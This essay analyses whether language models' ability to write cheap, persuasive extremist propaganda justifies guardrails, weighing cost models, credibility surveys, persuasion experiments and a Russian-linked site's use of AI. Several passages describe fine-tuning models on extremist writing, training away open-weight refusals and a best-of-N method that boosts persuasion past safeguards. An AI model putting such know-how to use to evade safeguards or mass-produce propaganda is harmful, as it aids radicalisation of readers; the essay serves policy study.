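# Whether cheap, persuasive extremist writing by language models justifies guardrails on general-purpose AI

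## The argument and its premises

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write extremist propaganda about as easily as they write cover letters, unless their developers prevent it. Some people who work on terrorism and AI policy argue that a model without limits could produce persuasive extremist manifestos in any quantity at almost no cost, and that some of this writing would help to cause violence. They conclude that companies building general-purpose models should limit what those models will write.

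The argument needs six premises:

1. An unguarded model, meaning one that never had such limits or has lost them, makes extremist text far cheaper to produce.
2. The text is good enough for readers to take it as genuine, and for it to persuade them.
3. Writing of this kind contributes to violence.
4. The model adds materially to what books, websites and human writers already supply.
5. Guardrails, the usual name for the limits, would prevent a good part of the added harm.
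6. Guardrails cost less than they save.

If all six hold, guardrails are justified.

Premises 1 to 4 describe an amount of harm, *H*, which is the violence that would not have happened if models did not write extremist text. Premise 5 is about *p*, the share of that harm that guardrails would prevent. Premise 6 introduces *C*, the total downsides of the guardrails, including the loss of legitimate requests that are refused. The argument is that *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Nobody can estimate these quantities reliably, but the inequality is still useful. A guardrail with almost no downsides could be justified even if *H* is small, but a large *H* would not justify one that every determined user can avoid.

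Premise 1, on cheapness, could be entirely true and *H* still close to zero if extremist movements were never short of text. Premise 2 contains two separate claims, that readers take the text for the genuine product of the group it imitates (credibility) and that it measurably changes what they believe (persuasion). The regulars on a neo-Nazi forum might accept a forged post as genuine without changing their views, because they already agreed with it. Premise 3 covers mobilisation, the further step in which a persuaded reader acts.

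### Models and guardrails

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. To write, the model predicts one piece, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Further training gets it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It can write propaganda without being taught to do so separately, because its training text includes sermons, editorials, party programmes and forum quarrels, and it can imitate these genres on request.

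The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses much the same definition.

The maker of a purpose-built propaganda tool usually takes an existing model and trains it further on a chosen body of text, a step called fine-tuning, until it writes in that style by default. In *AI Extremism*, Baele and Brace (2024) describe an example from 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a model on posts from the racist politics board on the forum 4chan and set a bot to post the results there.

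The difference matters because the maker of a purpose-built tool wants the propaganda and has no reason to add a guardrail. A general-purpose model can write propaganda because it can write, so a guardrail has to restrict one use of a skill that historians, novelists and content moderators also rely on. Most of *C* comes from this overlap.

In this debate, a guardrail is any measure by a model's developer or host that limits what the model will produce. Some guardrails are built into the model. Developers can remove extremist material from the training text and train the model to refuse certain requests. Other guardrails are applied by the host. A filter on the host's computers, often a second, smaller model, reads each request or answer and blocks some of them. Staff and software monitor accounts for patterns that no single request would reveal. Usage rules forbid certain purposes and give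 the host grounds to close an account.

This division matters for open-weight models, which developers publish as files that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter, and which nobody can recall. The files include the model's trained refusal, which whoever downloads them can train away, but not the original host's filters or account monitoring. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 safety report, identifies open-weight models as harder cases for both preventing and tracing misuse. An argument for guardrails on "AI" may therefore apply only to hosted services, and premise 5 has to account for that limit.

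### Extremist content and manifestos

*Extremism* (Berger, 2018) defines extremism as the belief that the success or survival of an in-group ("us") can never be separated from the need for hostile action against an out-group ("them"). Extremist content is therefore text that promotes hostility or violence against an out-group as necessary to the in-group's survival or success. The claim of necessity is central to this definition. In Berger's example, disapproving of a faith because of its tenets is not extremist, but demanding the arrest or deportation of everyone who holds it is. Similarly, a war is not necessarily extremist, but a genocidal war is.

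Berger counts acts ranging from verbal attacks to genocide as hostile, and he reserves the term "violent extremism" for the belief that the in-group needs violence. Much extremist content therefore never calls for violence. Premise 3 is about violence, so it fits violent extremism much better than extremism in general. Guardrails that are defended with premise 3 but applied to all extremist content would cover a lot of text that the premise gives no reason to restrict, much of it lawful in many countries.

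A manifesto sets out an ideology and calls for action, and attackers often publish one to justify an attack and inspire others. In *The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism*, Kupper, Christensen and colleagues (2022) use the narrower term "targeted violence manifesto" for a communication, generally written by one author before the attack, that justifies violence against a specific target through grievances, homicidal intentions or extreme ideology. They add that such texts signal membership of an online movement and help the attacker control the story afterwards.

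Both of those functions depend on the attack. The gunman who killed 23 people at a supermarket in El Paso in 2019 asked his online audience to spread his manifesto only if the attack succeeded. A model that can write any number of manifestos still cannot supply the attacks that made earlier ones famous, and it is an open question how much a manifesto helps a movement without an attack.

### Where the argument came from

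The argument took shape at the terrorism research centre of the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California. In 2019 Jason Blazakis, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse published *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda*, a study of GPT-2, then OpenAI's newest language model. They fine-tuned versions of it on four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, chosen to match the means of a small group without state backing. "Industrialization" referred to the speed, scale and ease of the writing, which they thought exceeded what a troll farm's human staff could manage.

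OpenAI at first held back the larger versions of GPT-2 while it decided whether to release them, and it published the full model in November 2019. Its announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, reported the Middlebury finding that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda, but also "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and that motivated people could build such models themselves anyway. Others took the Middlebury finding as a warning, but OpenAI considered it compatible with making the model public. That decision was not simply careless. A model's ability to write propaganda is a reason for its developer to restrict it only if the argument's other premises also hold, and in 2019 nobody had much evidence for them.

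*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) examined OpenAI's successor to GPT-2 and shifted the concern to general-purpose models themselves. GPT-2 had needed hours of fine-tuning to produce extremist text, and a version fine-tuned for white supremacist text could not easily switch to Islamist text. GPT-3 needed only a short prompt and no technical skill, and it could switch ideologies from one request to the next.

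McGuffie and Newhouse mainly feared that models similar in ability to GPT-3 would end up in the hands of people who would add no safeguards. They were less worried about GPT-3 itself, because it was available only through OpenAI's servers, where they thought the protections were strong. They advised creators and distributors to apply strong and consistent safeguards, and they also wanted public education, detection tools and changed norms in online communities.

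They offered less evidence on persuasion and violence. They judged the model's output themselves, using a list of features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, and did not test it on readers. They recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe such text and whether it would affect them, and they acknowledged that researchers still could not say precisely how much online radicalisation contributes to terrorist acts. Their study comes closest to making the whole argument, but it leaves premises 2 and 3 largely for others to establish.

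Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian accept premise 1 without reservation in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which they wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in July 2026. They write that generative AI "dramatically reduces the cost of producing persuasive content" and also translates that content and tailors it to particular audiences. They are much more doubtful about premise 2, pointing out that most propaganda fails and that many people who see extremist material reject it. They expect small changes that add up over time rather than a revolution.

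Byman and Subrahmanian want AI companies to have some obligation to install guardrails concerning dangerous chemical and biological agents. None of their five recommendations would limit the propaganda a model can write. One can therefore accept that propaganda has become cheap to produce without concluding that this justifies guardrails.

### Two standing replies

One reply is that books have always carried dangerous ideas, yet no one built printing presses to block them. Berger, cited by Kupper and colleagues, counts more than forty attacks and hate crimes inspired by *The Turner Diaries*, a white supremacist novel from 1978.

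The other premise is that models add little marginal uplift, meaning harm or ability beyond what people can already get elsewhere. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that when everybody can produce endless text, readers' attention is scarce, and terrorists have to compete for it like everyone else.

Both replies target premise 4. The reply about books also bears on premise 6, because a society that lets a novel linked to murder stay available has already made some judgment about how much it will give up to suppress an idea.

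### Propaganda and attack planning

An extremist might ask a model for text that other people will read or for help with an attack. Researchers generally treat these uses separately. Baele and Brace distinguish creating content from access to information and know-how, the CSIS brief has a section for each, and Glazzard and colleagues use four categories: propaganda, recruitment and radicalisation, reconnaissance, and attack methods. Public debate distinguishes the uses less carefully, and much of the evidence people cite in it is about planning attacks.

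In *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says that propaganda is the most common use Islamic State has made of AI so far. But the piece's strongest cases are about weapons and attack planning. They include the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025, which police called the first known incident of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, and a study of Boko Haram's use of AI for attack planning and bomb design. The safeguards Brobst wants also concern weapons, and would make models more reluctant to translate technical manuals or design replacement parts. Byman and Subrahmanian add a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, in which the chief accused reportedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket.

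These cases deserve attention, but they don't support premises 2, 3 and 4, because planning help works differently from propaganda. Planning help goes to someone who already means to do harm, and a single correct answer may be enough, so quantity hardly matters. Propaganda has to persuade other people, most of whom will ignore it, and quantity is the main thing a model is supposed to add. Uplift is also harder to judge for propaganda. An expert can check whether a set of instructions would work, but the effect of a manifesto depends on who reads it and what they already believe. Finally, investigators can recover a suspect's questions to a chatbot, but a reader moved by a pamphlet may never learn that a machine wrote it. A shortage of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for propaganda than for planning.

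Some extremist texts contain both ideology and tactical advice. Kupper and colleagues found that attackers used earlier manifestos for inspiration and for practical tips on targets, training and surveillance. The argument here concerns only the ideology in such texts, and the tactical advice belongs with attack planning. A guardrail may also treat the two differently, since a model that refuses to give the tactics can still write the ideology.

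Conversations with chatbots are harder to fit into this argument. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had talked over his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. Glazzard and colleagues discuss the case under recruitment and radicalisation. The exchanges contained no manifesto and had no wider readership, so they are not evidence that mass-produced extremist writing persuades anyone, whatever they show about the dangers of chatbots.

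## What becomes cheaper when a model does the writing

Premise 1 is that an unguarded model makes extremist text far cheaper to produce. Propagandists have to draft the text, translate it for readers elsewhere, adapt it to the idiom of a particular subculture, check the result, distribute it, and avoid getting caught. A model makes drafting and translation much cheaper, and adaptation too, though less reliably. It saves less on checking and does little to help with distribution or evading detection.

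### Why a model can write extremist text at all

The training text for general-purpose models usually includes some genuine extremist writing. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) estimated how much there is in Dolma, an open collection of English text with about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of Dolma comes from web collections that other developers also use, so the same documents have probably gone into most current models.

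They randomly sampled 200,000 documents and had several language models pick out the extremist ones, using three definitions of extremism, including Berger's. Another model rechecked the selection. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that had passed both rounds. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing and one left-wing. Six more contained hate speech but no extremist narratives. Most of the others were news reports, violently partisan writing, or political arguments from countries whose context was unclear.

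About 200 documents passed both rounds. Mattheis read 30 of them closely and found roughly half to be extremist or hateful, which suggests around 100 such documents in 200,000, or 1 in 2,000. Nikolaev and Mattheis call this a lower bound because they could not recheck the documents the models had rejected in the first round. The estimate is also rough because so few texts were read. Excluding hate speech, it would be closer to 1 in 3,000. But Dolma has about 5 billion documents that are not computer code, so even if the estimate is ten times too high, hundreds of thousands of them are extremist or hateful.

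None of the 30 texts was jihadist, possibly because online platforms remove material from banned terrorist organisations more strictly. Even so, McGuffie and Newhouse got GPT-3 to write Islamist propaganda with a short prompt. *Beyond the pale* counted documents and did not test what a model trained on them would write, so it shows that models have examples to imitate but not how many they need.

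### Which costs fall

The largest saving is in drafting. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of using models with that of a Chinese content service, which charges about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words. At that rate, ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month. The same quantity would cost $0.30 with Google's Gemini, or $9 with an open-weight model on a rented computer.

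Language models also make translation cheaper, and the translations may be better than what propagandists had before. Musser (2023) pointed out in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* that stilted phrasing and mistranslated idioms have often given foreign propagandists away. Language models rarely make mistakes that obvious, but Musser thought they might still struggle with the conventions of small communities.

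A 2023 guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes an attempt to use language models to imitate the writing of several extremist subcultures, including Islamic State's magazines and the forums of incels, men who blame women for their own lack of sexual relationships. The researchers had to fine-tune a model on each group's writing. Even then, it produced a lot of junk, and most of the remaining text was credible only after someone who knew the group's language corrected errors such as impossible geography. Longer texts needed more correction.

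Models have improved a great deal since then, and length is no longer much of an obstacle. *Models & Pricing*, the price list of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a maximum of 384,000 tokens for a single answer, which is longer than most novels. The share of junk is almost certainly smaller too. But someone who knows the group well still has to catch the remaining mistakes, and such people are harder to find than copywriters.

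Distribution is partly a writing job, so a model can do some of it. The election operation that Williams and colleagues designed had four stages (news articles, profiles for fake accounts, posts, and replies to those posts), and a model can write the text for all of them. It cannot supply real followers or stop a platform from closing the accounts. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. CyberScoop reported that Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that experimented with AI in 2023, apparently never reached large audiences on Meta's platforms. The section on premise 4 discusses whether distribution is the true bottleneck.

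It is unclear whether using a model lowers a propagandist's risk of getting caught. Propagandists could already fill a platform at almost no cost by posting the same message from many accounts, a tactic that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) calls CopyPasta. The repetition helps investigators spot the campaign, and a model can avoid it by wording every copy differently. But models leave other traces. By 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because nobody had read the output first. Where publishing the text is a crime, it is still a crime if a model wrote it.

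### Musser's cost model

Musser's analysis gives a way to put drafting and checking into one sum. It assumes that a person who used to write posts now reviews a model's drafts, keeps the usable ones, perhaps after a light edit, and throws the rest away. Let *W* be the hourly wage, *T* the hours needed to write one text by hand, *R* the hours needed to prompt for and review one draft, *M* the model's bill for one draft, and *u* the share of drafts that are usable. (Musser uses different letters for the same sum.) Then:

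- a text written by hand costs *W* × *T*;
- a usable text from a model and a reviewer costs (*W* × *R* + *M*) ÷ *u*.

Dividing by *u* accounts for the drafts the reviewer rejects. If half the drafts are usable, the reviewer has to go through two for every one that is published. If the model's own cost is negligible, using it saves money whenever *T* ÷ *R* is greater than 1 ÷ *u*. For a reviewer who works five times as fast as a writer, the model therefore saves money even if the reviewer rejects almost four drafts in five.

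Musser took wages from reports and job advertisements for Russian troll farms, which paid between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour for 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a human-written post cost 44 cents on average. There was no good evidence on how much faster reviewing is than writing, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 times from studies of programmers using AI. Across 10,000 random combinations of these values, the model became cheaper once about 25% of its drafts were usable. With 75% usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, roughly two-thirds of its writing costs. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

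These figures are from 2023, when OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-4 and Musser allowed an average of about one cent per post for computing. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's enterprise prices for general-purpose models ranged from $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna to $50 for GPT-6 Astra, so a 40-token post now costs at most a fifth of a cent. With these prices in the formula and everything else unchanged, the break-even share falls only from about 25% to about 20%. Even a free model would hardly change the result, because most of the cost was already the reviewer's time.

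The analysis also covers one guardrail, account monitoring. Musser assumed that each closed account would create between half an hour and two hours of extra work for the propagandist. If there were only one model, and 75% of its drafts were usable, the host would have to detect misuse in about 4% of drafts to make writing by hand cheaper again. If the propagandist could switch to an open-weight model with 70% usable drafts, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts, or 7 cents a post. Many open-weight models are now available. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the five most used models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI systems, were all open-weight in July.

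Musser's cost estimates are for short social media posts and exclude distribution. A manifesto takes longer to write and check, so its cost has to be estimated separately.

### A thousand long texts

Suppose a group wants 1,000 texts of about 1,500 words each. A writer needs four hours for each one and earns $15 an hour. With a model, someone on the same wage spends half an hour on each draft, and half the drafts are usable, so the group needs 2,000 drafts. Each draft uses 5,000 tokens of instructions and examples and 10,000 tokens of output, which leaves plenty of room for the billed reasoning that many current models produce before they answer.

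All of these numbers are assumptions except the prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one of the most capable public models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.22 and $0.66 outside peak hours. Hosted models may well refuse this work, so their prices are only a guide to the cost of computing. An open-weight model with its refusals trained away needs about as much computing as the original. Doubleword, which rents out access to other developers' models, lists DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash in its *Models & Pricing* at about the same price as V4 Flash.

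| Method | Human hours | Labour | Model's bill | Total | Per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer alone | 4,000 | $60,000 | none | $60,000 | $60.00 |
| Fable 5.2 with review | 1,000 | $15,000 | $880 | $15,880 | $15.88 |
| V4 Flash with review | 1,000 | $15,000 | $15 | $15,015 | $15.02 |
| V4 Flash, 1,000 drafts, no review | 0 | $0 | $8 | $8 | under $0.01 |

Using a model cuts the total cost, including human review, by about three-quarters. Review accounts for 94% of the bill with Fable 5.2, the expensive model, and 99.9% with the cheap one. Halving the price of Fable 5.2 would save $440, while halving the review time would save $7,500. If reviewers earn $1.41 an hour, the lowest of Musser's Russian wages, the expensive model's share of the bill rises to 38%, but the cheap model's is still about 1%.

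Better models reduce the cost mainly because their drafts need less correction. If 90% of the drafts were usable, the labour would cost about $8,300 instead of $15,000. A second model could also do some of the checking, although a group that cares about its doctrine would probably want a person to read the final version.

The claim that a model can write manifestos "at almost no cost" applies to the last row of the table, where nobody reads the text before publishing it. So does the comparison by Williams and colleagues, in which the human articles cost 15,000 times as much as Gemini's, because their figure for the model includes no human time. Ten minutes of checking per article at $15 an hour would add $750 a month, and the human articles would then cost only six times as much as the model's.

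Many extremists write without pay, so saving money may not matter much to them, but they would still save time. The 4,000 hours are about two years of full-time work and the 1,000 hours about six months, so the time saved could matter to a small group with only one or two capable writers. An attacker who wants a single manifesto saves only a few hours.

### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

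There is one good record of what happened when a real propaganda operation started using a model. DC Weekly posed as a Washington news site but was part of a Russian influence operation that planted false stories about Ukraine, including one that President Zelenskyy had bought yachts. Its other articles served mostly to make it look like a genuine news outlet. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected almost everything the site had published and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

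Until 20 September the site copied other outlets' articles word for word, mainly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the change because some articles still contained the model's notes, including a note that the text took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. The operators also used AI to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

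Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid inflating the increase. The range of topics also grew. Average entropy, a measure of how widely an article's content is spread over topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Coverage of crime and guns increased even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

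They then tested whether the articles had become worse. They chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to American adults, and included 880 participants in the analysis. Readers reported how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the level among people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

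This is good evidence that a propaganda operation can publish much more without an obvious loss of quality. It is weaker evidence about cost, because Wack and colleagues did not know what the operation spent. The model also replaced copying and pasting, which was already about as cheap as publishing can be, rather than paid writers. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, and the site published pro-Kremlin propaganda, which differs from extremist content.

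Copying had limited DC Weekly to articles that already had the slant its operators wanted. With a model, they could take a neutral or foreign-language article and give it that slant, so they had many more sources to choose from. Cheaper drafting cannot explain much of what changed at the site.

### Cheaper text and additional text

When texts become cheaper to write, a group may publish the same ones as before and spend less, or it may publish texts that nobody would otherwise have written. In the example above, a group that would have produced its 1,000 texts anyway saves about $45,000 or 3,000 hours, and its readers see no more propaganda than they would have without the model. The saving adds to the violence in *H* only if the group uses the money or time for something else harmful, such as recruiting.

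Additional text could increase *H* directly if people read it and it affects them. DC Weekly's extra articles are probably of this kind, as are translations into languages that a movement had never published in. CREST describes another possibility, in which a group keeps a small amount of human writing on its official website and fills an unofficial Telegram channel with synthetic text. CREST suggests that groups that care about theological quality might refuse to let a machine do their serious writing but might still use one for less important material.

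Additional text is cheapest when nobody checks it. Unchecked text may be good enough for a campaign that only wants to flood a conversation. It is less suitable for a manifesto, which has to present an ideology accurately to readers who know it well, and a group that wants that accuracy still has to pay for review.

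## Whether machine-written extremist text is believed and whether it persuades

Premise 2 is that readers take a model's extremist writing as genuine and that it persuades them. Researchers test credibility by showing people real and synthetic texts and asking where each one came from. They test persuasion by comparing the opinions of people who have read a text with those of people who have not. Mobilisation is harder to test because researchers have to record what people do afterwards.

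Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on another. Someone can change their mind after talking to what they know is a chatbot, so persuasion doesn't require the reader to think a human wrote the text. A sympathiser can decide to act for a movement without any change of belief, so mobilisation doesn't always require persuasion.

### Telling synthetic text from genuine text

The Middlebury team's white supremacist version of GPT-2, trained on attackers' full manifestos, answered most prompts with convincing radical prose, but always in the tone and grammar of a manifesto. GPT-3 could write in other genres. When McGuffie and Newhouse asked it about QAnon, a conspiracy theory that Donald Trump would defeat a secret cabal, it gave neutral and largely correct answers. After they showed it three slanted sample answers, it answered the same questions the way a believer would. It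 also wrote threads in the style of Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that closed in 2017, with several users replying to one another. Its antisemitic comments in Russian were understandable but less grammatical than its English.

McGuffie and Newhouse published the first or second output for each prompt, so they did not pick the best of hundreds. But they were the only judges, so their result is an informed opinion about credibility rather than a measurement of it.

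In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2024) tested whether machine-written extremist text is believable by surveying academics who had published peer-reviewed research on the language of Islamic State (ISIS) or of incels. One survey used paragraphs in the style of ISIS magazines, the other used posts in the style of incel forums, and both mixed synthetic texts with genuine ones. In the first task, the experts had to decide which texts came from the group, without knowing that a model had written some of them. They did know this in the second task.

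The CREST guide, which Baele and his colleagues based on this work, reports that in the first task the experts attributed fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS in 87% of their judgements, one percentage point more than for genuine paragraphs. In the second task they did only slightly better than random guessing and had little confidence in their answers.

This is strong evidence that a model can imitate a paragraph of extremist writing well enough to fool specialists. The 87% figure presumably applies to corrected paragraphs, not the model's raw output, much of which was junk. The model was good at using a group's insulting names for its enemies and at inventing short anecdotes, and a paragraph needs little else. A manifesto also has to keep an argument consistent over many pages, where readers have more chances to notice a mistake.

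Newer models could hardly do better on the first task, since the experts accepted the synthetic paragraphs as often as the real ones. But their output needs less correction to reach that standard, especially in long texts. Baele and his colleagues had completed their survey by 2022, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a current model or with complete manifestos.

Scholars also judge text differently from members of a group. The experts had only the text, while a follower of Islamic State would also consider which channel posted it and whether other channels repeated it. McGuffie and Newhouse thought that extremists' habitual distrust might make synthetic text less effective on them. On an anonymous forum, though, readers have little besides the writing to judge by.

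### What model-written propaganda consists of

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, examined the rhetoric of machine-written propaganda. They took the main claims of 1,000 news articles and asked three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3, to write a propaganda article on each. A classifier they trained on news articles labelled 99% of the GPT-4o and Mistral articles as propaganda, and 77% of the Llama articles. Three human annotators checked 200 of the Llama articles and mostly agreed with the classifier.

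All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling) than human propagandists did. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as the humans. Llama 3.1 used name-calling about a third as often as the humans, which would make an imitation of an extremist forum less accurate.

These counts of techniques don't measure any effect on readers' opinions. Jose and colleagues suggest that the emotional language may explain why people find machine-written propaganda persuasive. In the persuasion experiments, however, the models that changed the most opinions did so mainly by supplying facts, or claims that looked like facts.

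### The effect of reading an article

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested ordinary written propaganda in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles, of 151 to 308 words, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns probably linked to Russia or Iran. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples, then had it write three new articles.

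In a December 2021 survey, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of six topics. They said whether they agreed with the main claim on each of the six, and their answers on the four topics they had not read about served as the comparison.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
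| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Edited prompt, best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3 was therefore almost as persuasive as the human propagandists, and with a little human help it matched them. The last figure probably overstates the model's persuasiveness, because Goldstein and colleagues chose the best articles by checking which had persuaded the most respondents. A propagandist would need to run their own survey to do that.

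Only 38.7% of readers considered the original propaganda trustworthy, and they rated GPT-3's articles about the same or slightly higher. Yet agreement with the articles' claims nearly doubled in both cases. Many people evidently accept claims from an article they wouldn't call trustworthy, so low credibility does little to prevent persuasion.

The claims were narrow. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Most respondents had probably never thought about this, and they answered soon after reading an article that asserted it. Wack and colleagues tested readers of the Russian-linked site DC Weekly, who were likewise judging claims about a foreign war. People accept an unfamiliar claim about foreign policy much more readily than the claim that their own people can survive only through hostility to another.

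### The effect of a conversation

A reader can also argue with a model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models, and rated it again. Some instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model.

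Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) further than a message from GPT-4o, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points (52%). The messages must therefore have moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants had kept between 36% and 42% of the change.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of tailoring a model's arguments to individuals and found that they added little. They told the model what a participant thought and why, and they trained models on data that included people's age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Byman and Subrahmanian, like many others, worry that models will tailor propaganda to its audience, but these results give little support to the common fear that a model will find the one argument that persuades each reader.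 A model with months of someone's private messages might do better, and writing in a group's own dialect is a different kind of tailoring.

Facts helped much more. When the researchers told a model to focus on facts and evidence, it was 27% more persuasive than when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

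Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open-weight model more persuasive. At each turn of a conversation, the model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat a version of GPT-4o from 2024. The researchers warn that people promoting radical ideologies could use such methods to get around developers' safeguards. However, an extremist group would have trouble repeating the work from scratch, because the second model was trained on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured.

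*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared models with the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit. These included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points further. Models wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

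Across the conditions, persuasion again rose with the number of checkable claims, and their accuracy hardly mattered. Participants were also poor at noticing when a partner had made things up. That would help an extremist propagandist, who has no reason to be accurate.

The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A single conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect, and a propagandist who wanted a larger one would need repeated conversations.

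Opinions tied to political identity seem to move less than opinions on policy issues. In an experiment described in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The measures differ, so the comparison with policy issues is rough. But a smaller shift is what one would expect of people who already know which side they are on, as committed extremists do.

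### Conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy theories are closer to extremist belief than most policy questions are, because many accuse a particular group of secretly harming everyone else. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used GPT-4 Turbo to talk people out of them. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The model then spent three rounds arguing against the theory with some participants, responding to their evidence. The rest had a conversation about an unrelated subject.

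Belief fell by about 20% on average, and in the study with a follow-up it had not recovered two months later. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which reduced the number of participants in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but the 20% figure still held. In the original analysis, the average drop was 17 points in one study and 12 in the other, but only about 6 points among people who considered the theory most important to their view of the world, whose beliefs are the most like an ideology.

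The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has published a similar experiment in which short dialogues with AI also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. It is the closest of these experiments to extremist belief, but it tested whether AI could talk people out of such beliefs.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards trained away, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The sizes of the two effects were not statistically significantly different. Participants rated the model that argued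 for the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it.

So the true case was not clearly more persuasive than the false one on average, but it more often changed people's minds by a very large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The 7% still matters, because an extremist recruiter needs only a few people to move a long way.

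Costello and colleagues chose people who were undecided, so the experiments can't show how a model would affect someone who rejected the theory from the start or was already committed to it. They also had a model correct its false claims straight after the experiment. The correction took belief below its starting level, but it also means that nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted without a correction, which a recruiter would not provide.

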